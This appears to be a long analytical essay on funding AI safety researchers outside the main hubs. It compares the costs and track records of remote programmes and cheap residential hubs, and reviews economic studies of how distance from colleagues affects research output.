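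The founders knew they might become isolated. They planned to visit Boston, just under three hours away, at least once a month, invite a changing group of visitors and keep working with researchers elsewhere. They also intended to stay in Berkeley and Rhode Island until the Vermont building was ready in late spring. It is unclear how long the lab lasted in Vermont or whether its members kept up the monthly trips.

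## The case for funding people where they already live

The founders of Cavendish Labs planned to keep working with researchers elsewhere after they moved to Vermont. If people can work together well at a distance, many of them may not need to move. A funder could pay researchers to work from home, match them with mentors online and fly them to London or the Bay Area for a week or two at a time. The researchers' partners would keep their jobs, their children would stay at the same schools, and no charity would have to fill and maintain a house.

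The main remote programmes give people colleagues and sometimes a mentor, but they pay little or nothing towards living costs. Participants still need a grant, a job or savings.

### Three remote programmes

AI Safety Camp started in 2018 with in-person events and went online during the pandemic. People with some research experience propose projects, the organisers help them improve their plans, and each project leader picks a team from the applicants. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects for January to April 2026. The camp expected team members to work ten hours a week and join a weekly meeting.

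The 2025 camp received 405 applications for 32 projects, and AI Safety Camp (2025) lists mixed results. One team found that larger language models revise their beliefs more consistently with the laws of probability. Another found that attackers can get harmful answers from a chatbot more easily with several messages than with one. A third made short videos and handed out flyers in San Francisco for three months.

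Chris Leong, the former CEEALAR resident, has joined the camp and led a project there. He thought it should reject more projects, because newcomers can't easily tell which ones matter. Linda Linsefors, then one of the organisers, replied that every project already needs a sensible account of how it could reduce risks from AI.

AI Safety Camp is cheap to run. Remmelt Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* (2026), put the basic cost of the next camp at up to $126,000, or up to $840 per person with 30 projects of five people each. Stipends at the rates the camp has offered, $1,500 for project leaders and $1,000 for team members, would raise the average to around $2,000 per person. In 2025 the camp could afford stipends only for project leaders and for team members in low-income countries.

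In 2024, when the camp was in danger of closing, a former participant who supported it made a rough guess that it was 50 times cheaper than MATS, but thought MATS achieved more overall. Camp participants work 140 hours (ten hours a week for 14 weeks), while full-time MATS fellows work about 400 hours in ten weeks. Much of the camp's cost advantage comes from offering part-time work to people who pay their own rent.

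SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, uses more established mentors. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants work five to 20 hours a week for three months, and most projects lead to a paper or preprint. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, reports that the programme had 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, with mentors from SPAR's partners, which include Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and several leading universities.

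SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Running a program online saves rent but doesn't add mentors, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often have more strong applicants than places. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten.

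Kairos says adding a participant costs little but doesn't give a figure. *Head of SPAR*, its 2026 job advertisement, mentions stipends for participants only as a possibility. Kairos' programmes have trained more than 1,000 people, and it has traced about 80 who went on to full-time jobs at AI safety organisations. It thinks it deserves much of the credit, partly because many of the 80 had no contact with other programmes. Some would probably have entered the field anyway.

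Apart Research, which ran the hackathon in Bogotá, asks for a much shorter commitment at first. Anyone can enter a weekend competition, and Apart invites people with promising projects to develop them further. This table uses figures Apart published in November 2025. Most of the cost is staff support, and Apart's partners donate computing power on top.

| Stage | Length | Participants so far | Cost per person |
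|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | A weekend | More than 5,000 | About $40 |
| Studio | Four to six weeks | 45 since December 2024 | About $1,000 |
| Fellowship | Four to six months | 105 | About $5,000 |

Apart's fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers. One, on manipulative behaviour by chatbots, was among the 1.8% of submissions that a leading machine-learning conference chose for a talk. Apart also counted 30 people who had gone on to jobs at more than 20 organisations. That is a small share of its 5,000 participants, but most of them had taken part for only a weekend.

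### An outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, from January 2024, is the most careful evidence on any of these programmes. The camp commissioned it, and two of Arb's directors were former participants. Sam Holton did the analysis independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on a draft.

Holton looked up 101 people from three online camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 had published their first research on AI or AI safety since the camp. He then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. He estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. A camp for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, so he put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000.

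By comparison, Holton found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people to learn research skills averaged $53,000 a year. The camp looks like good value even if its true success rate is somewhat lower than he thought, but the rate could be much lower. Only four of the 24 people who answered his survey said the camp had been pivotal. If it changed nobody else's career among the 249 people he was trying to reach, the rate is 1.6%, and each new researcher cost between $37,500 and $187,500.

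Holton preferred the higher rate because people can change careers without answering a survey. But he had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Several former participants also say the camp only brought them into the field sooner. Ariel Gil, who works on AI standards, thinks he would have started full-time work at least a year later without it, and JJ Hepburn estimates his own delay would have been 18 months or more. But Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to Apollo Research, thinks he might never have entered the field without the camp.

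The evaluation also counts researchers without assessing the quality of their work, which some donors doubted. Oliver Habryka, for instance, thought the camp had got worse and stopped supporting it. Linsefors replied that Habryka had changed his mind just as money became scarce across the field, and that a camp open to many approaches will always include projects that any one person dislikes. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has since offered to match up to $110,000 in donations to the camp.

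### A short time together, then home

Remote programmes can also bring people together briefly. One research programme, planned for July to October 2026, would begin with a week in person in Cambridge. Participants would then work part time from home for eight to ten weeks, in teams of two to four, each with a mentor and a research manager. They could keep their jobs or continue their studies, and would not have to move. They would not need savings either, because the organisers would pay for travel, meals and accommodation for the week in Cambridge.

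Kairos built its largest programme online but has become more enthusiastic about meeting in person. It now considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already learned about AI safety to start working on it full time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Its own staff work remotely and meet three times a year. This supports bringing researchers together for short visits, though Kairos is judging its own workshops.

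Everyone in an Apart hackathon enters the same online competition, but people near a local site can work there together. The November 2025 hackathon had more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups.

*Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* gives the 2026 competition's results by city, which allow a rough comparison between teams in host cities and teams elsewhere. Teams in the 17 host cities entered 129 of the 216 projects, and 30 of those (23%) finished in the top fifth. Of the 87 projects from elsewhere, about 13 (15%) did. Without Bogotá, which did unusually well, the host cities' share falls to 20%. The difference could easily be chance, and some teams in host cities may have worked from home. One of the three winning teams from Latin America took part remotely from Cali, Colombia.

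### Feedback, company and motivation

An independent researcher in London described struggling to improve without feedback from more experienced people. The researcher had spent nine months learning skills and a few more working alone, and had come close to getting jobs at local organisations. Each idea took a long time to test, so it was hard to know whether to persist with it or try another. The researcher was looking for others in London to work alongside. Someone without an employer or a shared office can be as isolated in a main hub as anywhere else.

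A good remote programme gives people regular feedback. In the 2025 camp, the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave a weekly talk and met each of his four students individually nearly every week. Two of the students became co-authors of his paper. Another project in the camp had 23 people, and its leader could hardly have given each of them that much attention.

Ryan Kidd of MATS doubts that this kind of support can usually replace a longer apprenticeship. In his reply to Arb's evaluation, he argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often depends on knowledge that mentors find hard to put into words. A newcomer can pick up some of that knowledge by watching how a mentor reacts to a strange result, but has fewer chances to do so in a weekly call. An AI Safety Camp organiser answered that the camp serves different people, including those with jobs who want to try research in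 their spare time. The organiser agreed that MATS fellows were better off with MATS than with the same money alone, but was less sure how MATS compared with funding researchers in cheaper places.

Encouragement may also be weaker online. One former participant said that the camp had mainly given them the confidence to treat research as something they were allowed to do. They guessed that about a quarter of their group had needed this encouragement, and that it would work 20 times better in person. That figure is only a guess, but it fits what Kairos has noticed about workshops. For someone who has been reading about AI safety alone for a year, a weekend with 30 others who take it seriously could matter more than another online course.

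Working from home also takes a lot of self-discipline. Leong says the weekly meetings of his camp project several times made him finish work he would otherwise have put off until the next day, and that the stipend made him worry less about money. A team that expects results every week can provide some of the pressure of an office. But the camp lasts only three months, and a researcher on a year's grant needs another source of deadlines afterwards.

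Funders also learn less about applicants they never meet. A funder reading an application from Jakarta may have only a research plan and a reference from someone it doesn't know. Remote programmes can give it finished work to judge. Sami Jawhar got a job at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, largely because of a project from an Apart hackathon. SPAR ends each round with an online conference where participants present their research to staff from METR, Redwood Research and other organisations. Of 20 people who answered Arb's question about job applications, 14 had mentioned their camp project in an application. Two thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs.

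Kairos is also testing a shared database that lets programmes recommend candidates, with their consent, to employers and to one another. It began with organisations in the United States. If it spreads, a researcher in Nairobi who impressed a SPAR mentor would no longer depend on that mentor knowing the right funder.

Apart Research's experience suggests that good results don't always make up for being far from funders. It nearly ran out of money in 2025, and wrote that it should have spent more time in San Francisco and London because it usually heard about funders' doubts only after they had made a decision. Its location was not the main cause of the shortfall, however. By Apart's account, the Long-Term Future Fund rated its application highly but couldn't afford such a large grant.

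### When a cheap hub still helps

Some people who could work from home would still be better off in a cheap hub, for example because home is expensive. A researcher with a £40,000 grant could have over £800 a month more left at CEEALAR, even at its highest subsidised price, than after paying rent and bills in London. Remote programmes are also little use to people who can't pay rent while taking part. A free room in Blackpool would house them for three months, which a $1,000 stipend won't do in most rich countries.

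Someone can live at CEEALAR and join SPAR from there, working with a mentor online and asking other residents over dinner about a bug or a confusing paper. This could especially suit newcomers, who need time to learn and help from someone more experienced, since few low-cost hubs have many senior researchers.

A hub provides company only if other people use it. Belgrade's office had one regular user for much of its first year, so a researcher who moved there for company might have found more in a weekly video call. People who mostly need advice on a particular kind of research may also get more from a remote team of specialists than from housemates working on something else.

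A low-cost hub in another city doesn't help a parent who can't leave Denver. It also adds little for someone who lives rent-free with family and works well alone, someone who already has good colleagues in a university department, or an engineer who keeps a full-time job and spends five hours a week on SPAR. An experienced researcher with regular collaborators might gain more from two weeks at LISA than from a year in a cheaper town where nobody works on the same problem.

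## How much money a cheaper location saves

A cheap hub saves a funder money only if the total cost of supporting a researcher falls, and rent is only part of that cost. The funder may also pay for food, flights, an office, programme staff and compute (rented processors and paid access to AI models). Several of these cost about the same in Cape Town as in Berkeley.

### The Cape Town budget

AI Safety South Africa budgeted about $20,500 per fellow for three months of its 2026 fellowship in Cape Town, according to its appeal on Manifund. The appeal summarized the budget in percentages, which this table converts into dollars.

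| Item | Share | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fee to the fiscal sponsor | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Other overhead | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Office | 2% | $410 |
| Compute | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

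The office cost about $137 a month per fellow, or 2% of the total cost, while stipends and accommodation together made up 56%. A programme that moves to a cheaper city therefore has to save mainly on stipends and accommodation.

The real cost was higher than $20,500. The budget excludes mentors' pay, which comes from their universities and companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the cloud company Lambda provided processors, so $410 understates how much compute the fellows used. Other overhead comes to only $8,200 for ten fellows, which would cover a director's salary for only a short time. Open Philanthropy's $117,000 grant to AI Safety South Africa for general support probably covered some of the staff's time. If a third of that grant went to the fellowship, it added $3,900 per fellow to the cost.

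### MATS costs twice as much, mostly because of compute

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, almost exactly twice the Cape Town figure. Most of the difference is unrelated to location, so these figures don't show that Berkeley and London are twice as expensive as Cape Town.

For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. If Kidd used those terms, compute accounts for about $11,600 of the $20,300 gap between the two programmes, and the larger stipend for another $5,600. That leaves only about $3,100 for differences in housing, food, flights and staff.

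Kidd's figure is also a marginal cost, the amount MATS would spend on one more fellow when it already has its directors, office and application system. The average cost is probably much higher. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations totalling about $20.9 million in 2025, or more than $100,000 for each of roughly 200 fellows a year. Some of that money was probably for later years, and some pays for the six- to 12-month extensions that about three-quarters of fellows go on to do. The average for the 12-week programme alone is therefore between $40,800 and $100,000.

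An office is a small expense even in Berkeley. MATS spent $2.93 million in 2024, including $1.28 million on staff and $116,000 (4%) on premises, according to Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax filings. The percentage is rough, because the filing shows no grants to individuals and a charity that used to handle MATS's finances may have paid some of that year's bills.

MATS has become more expensive since Kidd gave his figure. In autumn 2026 it paid fellows $5,000 a month and provided $8,000 a month for compute. For the 12-week programme that starts in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. The compute budget for that programme is up to $8,000 a month for fellows on non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 for those on technical ones. If everything else costs what it did in the summer, a fellow who spends the full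 compute budget will cost about $57,000 on a non-technical track and $81,000 on a technical one.

### A bed in Blackpool

CEEALAR looks far cheaper than either fellowship. Its planned 2026 budget of £270,000, divided among about 20 residents, comes to £1,125 a month each. Three months would cost about $4,400 per resident at the exchange rate in its appeal, roughly $1.31 to the pound.

That figure covers a bed, food, a desk and CEEALAR's staff, but most residents receive no stipend. It also excludes compute, a mentor and the price of the buildings, which CEEALAR got from Colbourn. A £30,000 roof repair would add £125 per resident per month for a year if it came on top of the budget. But the £270,000 includes hackathons and a fellowship that CEEALAR hadn't yet started, and residents who can afford to pay reduce the amount donors must give. With 30 residents, the cost per resident would fall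 towards £750 a month, since heating and managers cost nearly the same when a third of the beds are empty.

CEEALAR says it costs roughly half as much as London or San Francisco. A researcher in London might pay £1,740 a month for rent and bills, £450 for a hot desk at LISA and £340 for weekday meals there. That comes to £2,530, so CEEALAR's £1,125 is a little less than half. CEEALAR also says its mentoring, events and other support would cost a resident £20,000 to £30,000 or more to buy separately. That is much harder to believe, because it is more than the cost of housing and feeding someone at CEEALAR for a year.

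### The same fellowship in two cities

PIBBSS allows a fairer comparison between locations because it ran its fellowship in London in summer 2026 and planned to run it in Cape Town that winter. Under its newer name, PrincInt, it offered London fellows $4,000 a month plus housing support. For Cape Town, PIBBSS listed $3,000 a month, accommodation, meals on workdays and a return flight.

The lower stipend saves $3,000 per fellow over three months, or $60,000 for a group of 20. Flights offset some of this saving. The other Cape Town budget includes an average of $1,025 per fellow for travel, but *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, said at least 30% of fellows would be South African. If those fellows needed no flights, travel for the others would cost nearly $1,500 each. The London announcement did not mention flights, though PIBBSS may have paid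 for some.

PIBBSS did not give housing costs for either city, but payments at other London fellowships give an idea of London's. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship at LISA, pays £6,000 plus £2,000 towards housing for people who don't already live in London. Scaled to three months, that would be about $15,200. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offers £12,000 (about $15,800), with travel, a desk and weekday lunches but no separate housing payment. The Cape Town fellowship spent about $11,500 on stipend and accommodation, a saving of around $4,000.

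These figures give an estimate of what the Cape Town fellowship would have cost in London. The estimate below adds PIBBSS's $1,000 a month to the stipend and uses Pivotal's housing payment and LISA's full prices for desks and meals. It also assumes that research managers earn twice as much in London, which is a guess.

| Item, for three months | Cape Town | London |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $9,430 | $12,430 |
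| Accommodation | $2,050 | $3,800 |
| Research managers' salaries | $1,845 | $3,690 |
| Office | $410 | $1,775 |
| Meals | $820 | $1,340 |
| Everything else | $5,945 | $5,945 |
| Total | $20,500 | about $29,000 |

By this estimate, Cape Town saves about $8,500 per fellow, or 29%. More than half of the saving comes from the stipend and accommodation. The saving on housing is larger if Pivotal's payment doesn't cover a fellow's whole rent. But a programme that could get spare desks at LISA for less than the full price would save less by leaving London.

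A funder with $290,000 could support 10 fellows in London or 14 in Cape Town. The saving is much smaller than the difference in rents might suggest, because most of the budget falls less than rent does, or not at all.

### Costs that are the same everywhere

Compute is the clearest example of a cost that doesn't fall in a cheaper location. A researcher in Blackpool pays the same price as one in Berkeley to use the same data centres. Subscriptions to AI models that write and test code also cost the same in both places.

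Mentors' time doesn't get cheaper either if the mentors stay where they are, because a call to South Africa takes up as much of their day as a meeting in Berkeley. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, or 12 hours over the programme. Some safety researchers could earn $400,000 a year at AI companies, and at that rate 12 hours are worth about $2,400, more than the Cape Town fellowship spent on a fellow's accommodation.

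A hub can save money on research managers by hiring them locally at local salaries. But a small programme may lose much of that saving, because choosing fellows, finding mentors and keeping accounts take a good deal of work even for ten people, while MATS can spread the same work over 120. Flights to a remote hub also usually cost more, and travel costs rise further if fellows later go to London or San Francisco to meet employers.

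As researchers use more compute, these fixed costs take up more of the budget, so cheap rent saves a smaller share of it. The compute budget at MATS was smaller than the stipend in summer 2026, but it can be two and a half times as large in the following winter's programme. The next table adds MATS's winter compute budgets to the estimate for London and Cape Town.

| Compute per fellow | Total in London | Total in Cape Town | Saving |
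|---|---|---|---|
| $410 | $29,000 | $20,500 | 29% |
| $24,000 (non-technical maximum) | $52,600 | $44,100 | 16% |
| $48,000 (technical maximum) | $76,600 | $68,100 | 11% |

The percentage saved is also the share of output a researcher could lose by working in Cape Town before London became better value. Someone who needs hardly any compute could lose up to 29% of their output, while someone who spends $48,000 on experiments could lose just over 11%.

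These are the most MATS will pay, and many fellows probably spend less. MATS also gets some compute for free, since OpenAI donated model access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026. Still, a funder looking for savings should start with people whose main expense is living costs, such as mathematicians, lawyers, historians and newcomers who are still reading. For someone who runs large experiments, a discount on compute could easily save more than a cheap flat. A 20% discount on $48,000 of compute would save $9,600, more than moving from London to Cape Town would.

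### Paying people by where they live

A cheaper location saves the funder money only if the funder pays people less there. A researcher who moves from Berkeley to Belgrade on the same $55,000 grant keeps the whole saving. If the funder cuts the grant until it buys only the same standard of living as before, the funder gets the saving and the researcher has no financial reason to move. A smaller cut would divide the saving between them, but supporters of cheap hubs sometimes promise all of it to both.

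One compromise is to adjust only part of a salary for the local cost of living. *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits*, by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, describes a formula that starts from the average income in Oxford and adjusts half of each base salary for the cost of living. In a city where living costs half as much as in Oxford, an employee would start at 75% of the Oxford salary. PIBBSS's stipend in Cape Town is also 75% of its London stipend, though PIBBSS houses its fellows as well.

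The argument for adjusting pay by location is that the same salary buys more in some places than in others. Someone earning $40,000 may be able to save a great deal in Nairobi but nothing in New York. A funder that paid New York salaries in Nairobi could employ fewer people and would probably attract many applicants who mostly wanted the money. Giving What We Can wants its staff to care about its mission, and suggests that people more interested in earning take a well-paid job elsewhere and donate.

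Opponents of location-based pay reply that salaries should depend on the work. Scott Markovits, who founded a company that makes software for remote meetings, told the European start-up news site Sifted that paying someone half as much as a colleague for the same job was bad for a company's culture. An executive at Oyster, which helps companies employ people abroad, added that cost-of-living indexes use broad averages and are a poor guide to an individual's expenses. A researcher in Cape Town may be repaying an American student loan or supporting parents in another country. Laptops and flights are no cheaper there. Someone who saves a share of a low local salary will also find it hard to pay a deposit in Berkeley later.

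Fully adjusting pay for the local cost of living also means that a researcher who would be equally comfortable anywhere may as well choose San Francisco, at the funder's expense. A funder could avoid this by considering each applicant's total cost when deciding whom to support, which would give someone in a cheap city an advantage over an equally good applicant in an expensive one.

For grants of a year or more, partly adjusting the amount for local living costs seems most sensible, because it gives both the funder and the researcher a reason to prefer the cheaper place. Short fellowships can work without this adjustment. MATS offers the same stipend in Berkeley and London and provides housing in both, so fellows don't have to cover the difference in housing costs, which is the biggest difference in living costs.

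### How long a new hub takes to repay its cost

Setting up a new hub costs money, and AI Safety South Africa's $117,000 grant for general support is a rough guide to how much. If a hub saved $8,500 per fellow, it would have to host 14 fellows to recover that sum. With ten fellows at a time, it would do so during its second cohort.

This assumes that the $117,000 is needed only once. If the hub needs the same amount every year for staff whom the fellowship's own budget doesn't cover, it must host 14 fellows a year to break even. Hosting ten would save $85,000 a year, leaving the funder $32,000 a year worse off than if it had supported them in London. Heavy use of compute doesn't change these figures, because it reduces the saving as a share of the budget but not in dollars.

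A residential hub in a very cheap building could repay its cost faster. A house like CEEALAR would save about £28,000 a month if it housed 20 people who would otherwise each cost £2,530 a month in London. Those savings would take less than five months to cover the £130,000 Colbourn paid for the hotel, not counting repairs and the time it takes to fill the rooms. A charity could also sell the building afterwards, although it might not find a buyer quickly because Blackpool has many empty hotels.

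But few of CEEALAR's residents would otherwise have had a grant to live in London, so housing most of them, at £1,125 a month each, is an extra expense. CEEALAR saves donors money only if they would otherwise have paid the full cost of supporting at least nine of its 20 residents in London. If not, its value depends on what the additional people achieve.

How quickly a hub pays for itself matters more if AI systems may soon do much of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate,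 mostly because of AI. The update's simpler models give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer to arrive.

Suppose a funder starts a hub in December 2026 for $117,000 and each cohort of ten saves $85,000. If the hub runs two cohorts in 2027, it saves $170,000 and recovers its cost that year, whatever happens later. If it takes all of 2027 to prepare and runs its first two cohorts in 2028, the saving depends on whether human researchers are still doing the same work then. If there is a 50% chance that they are, the expected saving in 2028 is $85,000, which doesn't cover the cost. The chance would have to be about 69% for the hub to be expected to break even by the end of 2028.

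The faster of these schedules is possible but tight. AI Safety South Africa was still raising money in September 2025 for a fellowship that began in January, but it already had staff, local members and a university partner. PIBBSS took applications until July 2026 for a programme due to begin in November. A founder who arrives in a city with no existing AI safety community would probably need longer.

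Even if the forecast is right, people may still have plenty to do. AI that outperforms researchers at building AI might still need humans to check whether it is safe, and governments would need advice more urgently. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace of development, which would give new hubs more time. But money saved in 2028 is little use to a funder who thinks the most important research has to happen in 2027. Such a funder should care most about how much good work researchers do in the next few months, and might reasonably pay for Berkeley if researchers would do more of it there.

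Short AI timelines are a good reason to avoid long leases and new buildings, but not to avoid cheap places that already exist. Sasha Cooper advised CEEALAR not to commit permanently to the view that everything will be decided by 2027. CEEALAR can fill its empty beds for little beyond the cost of food, so a funder who moved researchers there from London would start saving in the first month.

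## What distance from colleagues does to research

Moving a researcher from London to Cape Town pays off only if they lose less than 29% of their output, or about 11% if they use a lot of compute. Nobody has run a controlled study of how much output a researcher loses by leaving an AI safety hub. But economists have measured how distance affects inventors, university scientists and start-ups, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

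### Inventors in large clusters

Agglomeration is the gain in productivity that people get from being near others in the same line of work. The economist Enrico Moretti (2021) estimated it from patents that American inventors filed between 1971 and 2007. He compared how many patents each inventor filed with the size of the local cluster, the group of inventors in the same field and city. He also controlled for lasting differences between inventors, so that talented people living in large clusters would not skew the result.

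Moretti found that inventors produce about 4.8% more patents when their cluster is twice as large (an elasticity of 0.0676). If the same elasticity held for AI safety, each researcher in a main hub of 500 would produce about 24% more than one in a cheap hub of 20. Someone who moved from the main hub to the cheap one would therefore lose about 20% of their output. The move would still be worthwhile for a mathematician, but not for someone who runs large experiments.

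But the elasticity may not measure the effect of clusters. Inventors might move to large clusters just as their careers take off, or a local subsidy might increase both the number of inventors and the number of patents. Moretti ran two tests to rule out these explanations. Wiebe (2026) found serious errors in both tests in a comment with the same title as Moretti's paper, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*.

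One test covered inventors who moved between cities, but its equation did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe corrected this, he found no effect. The other test used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict each cluster's growth. Moretti's code did not sort the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original paper, published Wiebe's comment in July 2026.

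Wiebe leaves open the possibility that clusters matter, since the patent data may record some moves wrongly, which could hide a real effect. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, he lists eight further problems, and some of the corrections strengthen the case for concentration. For example, the link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in large clusters than Moretti reported. But patents from larger clusters are of lower quality, judging by citations, and Wiebe suggests that big companies there may file many patents mainly for use in lawsuits. He advises readers not to change their minds much because of Moretti's paper. Coefficient Giving had hired him to extend the paper because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its housing policy grants.

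Wiebe's ten criticisms do not cover Moretti's evidence from Rochester, New York, the home of Kodak. Digital photography ruined Kodak's business, and the city's high-tech cluster shrank by about half between 1996 and 2007. Rochester inventors who worked at other firms and outside photography became about 20% less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. This is better evidence of cause and effect, because digital photography had little to do with these inventors' work. But it comes from only one city, and a city's decline can make people less productive in other ways.

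Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used taxes to separate the effect of top inventors on local inventors from the tendency of ambitious people to choose the same places. Top inventors tend to leave states that raise income tax on high earners, and a tax rise in New Jersey should not directly affect the work of inventors already living in California. They used these tax differences to predict where top inventors would move between 1977 and 2009. They estimate that one more arrival raised patenting by local inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% among those who had shared neither an employer nor a patent with the top inventors who moved in.

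That 4% is the more relevant figure for independent researchers, who don't share an employer with anyone. But these percentages can't hold everywhere. Local inventors in the Santa Clara area, which includes much of Silicon Valley, filed about 4,300 patents a year, and it is hard to believe that one newcomer caused another 260. The percentages are more plausible for places with few inventors, where one excellent arrival can change a lot. If so, a cheap hub might gain more from attracting one very good senior researcher than several beginners.

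### Teams split between cities

A researcher who moves to a cheaper city may leave their collaborators behind. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more. It measured how far each team's work "disrupted" its field, using 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents.

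Their measure depends on what later authors cite. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. A positive score suggests people treat the paper as a new starting point, while a negative one suggests it developed earlier work. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

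Among papers by teams in a single city, 28% had a positive score, compared with 22% when team members were more than 600 km apart. Much of this gap came from differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and other factors, and compared the same authors' work in both kinds of team, the figures were 20.4% for single-city teams and 19.5% for remote ones. For patents, they were 58.2% and 56.5%. These relative declines of 3–4% are much smaller than the percentage of costs a low-cost hub can save.

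Distance had a larger effect on which tasks scientists did. Lin and colleagues also collected author contribution statements from nearly 90,000 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when their team was in one city and 51% of the time when it was spread across more than one. They were about as likely to perform experiments either way.

Distance affected junior researchers most. In single-city teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of both helping to conceive the research, however different their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for authors with equal citation counts, but 23% if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. A newcomer in Blackpool who works with a well-known mentor in Berkeley may therefore get a list of experiments to run and little practice in choosing them. AI safety programmes could counter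 this by asking mentors to plan projects with their fellows, which they can do by video call.

It is unclear how much of this is due to distance itself. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) quotes the sociologist James Evans, who has worked with Wu, as seeing a "huge premium" from creating things on site, but adds that the reason for the correlation is uncertain. Teams may recruit a distant specialist only after settling on an idea, and that specialist would have had little part in conceiving it even if they had worked on site. Remote teams' papers also received more citations on average. The data exclude conference papers, which make up much of machine-learning researchers' published work.

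Lin and colleagues count a team as on-site if its members work together, whichever city they are in, so their results don't favour any particular city. Five people working together in Cape Town are an on-site team, just like five in San Francisco, but three in Cape Town with two colleagues in London are not. A funder who wants to avoid this loss could move a whole team to a cheap hub.

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams that had published together at one institution and then again after at least one member had left. A team had about a 10% chance of producing highly disruptive work in a given year. That chance fell by 0.6 percentage points on average when the members split up, and was down more than two points by the fourth year after the split.

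But Chen and colleagues found that the penalty had disappeared by the 2010s, and that after 2015 separated teams were slightly more likely to produce disruptive papers. They credit video calls, shared documents and similar tools, and found a smaller penalty in countries with more broadband connections. Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period. One possible reason is that they compared cities while Chen and colleagues compared institutions, so two universities across the street from each other count as on-site in Lin's study and remote in Chen's. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations. The evidence therefore conflicts for recent years, which matter most for a hub opening in 2027.

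### Scientists who lost their colleagues

Good scientists tend to work near one another, so it is hard to tell whether their colleagues make them better. In 1933, within months of taking power, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, which gave economists a way to test the effect of colleagues.

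In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) traced every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Between 13% and 18% of them lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Those who stayed in the worst-hit departments published no less than those in departments that had lost nobody, even when Waldinger counted only departures within their own specialism. In the 2012 version, he adds that losing even very high-quality scientists made no difference to how much their remaining colleagues published.

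Losing an average co-author to dismissal reduced the average physicist's output by about 13% and the average chemist's by 16.5%. Output fell only if the two had published together in the previous four years. Many of these pairs worked at different universities and wrote to each other by post.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, reports a similar result in modern biology and medicine. After 112 eminent scientists died unexpectedly while still active, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Co-authors who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist lost the most, while having worked in the same place mattered less. Both studies suggest that an established researcher can leave a main hub without much harm if the collaborations survive the move.

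Students depended much more than established researchers on the people around them. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010), a separate study of German mathematics departments, found that doctoral students did far better under stronger professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's staff made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, and the benefits continued later in their careers. The losses studied were severe, with departments such as Göttingen losing more than half their mathematicians. Waldinger's explanation for the difference is that young researchers don't yet belong to a professional network outside their own university.

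These are old results from a dictatorship, and the scientists who remained may have worked differently for many reasons. Waldinger checked whether changes in funding or the number of committed Nazis in a department could explain his findings, and thought they could not. A larger difference from AI safety is that professors in the 1930s had secure jobs and years of experience, while most people who want to use a cheap hub are more like the students.

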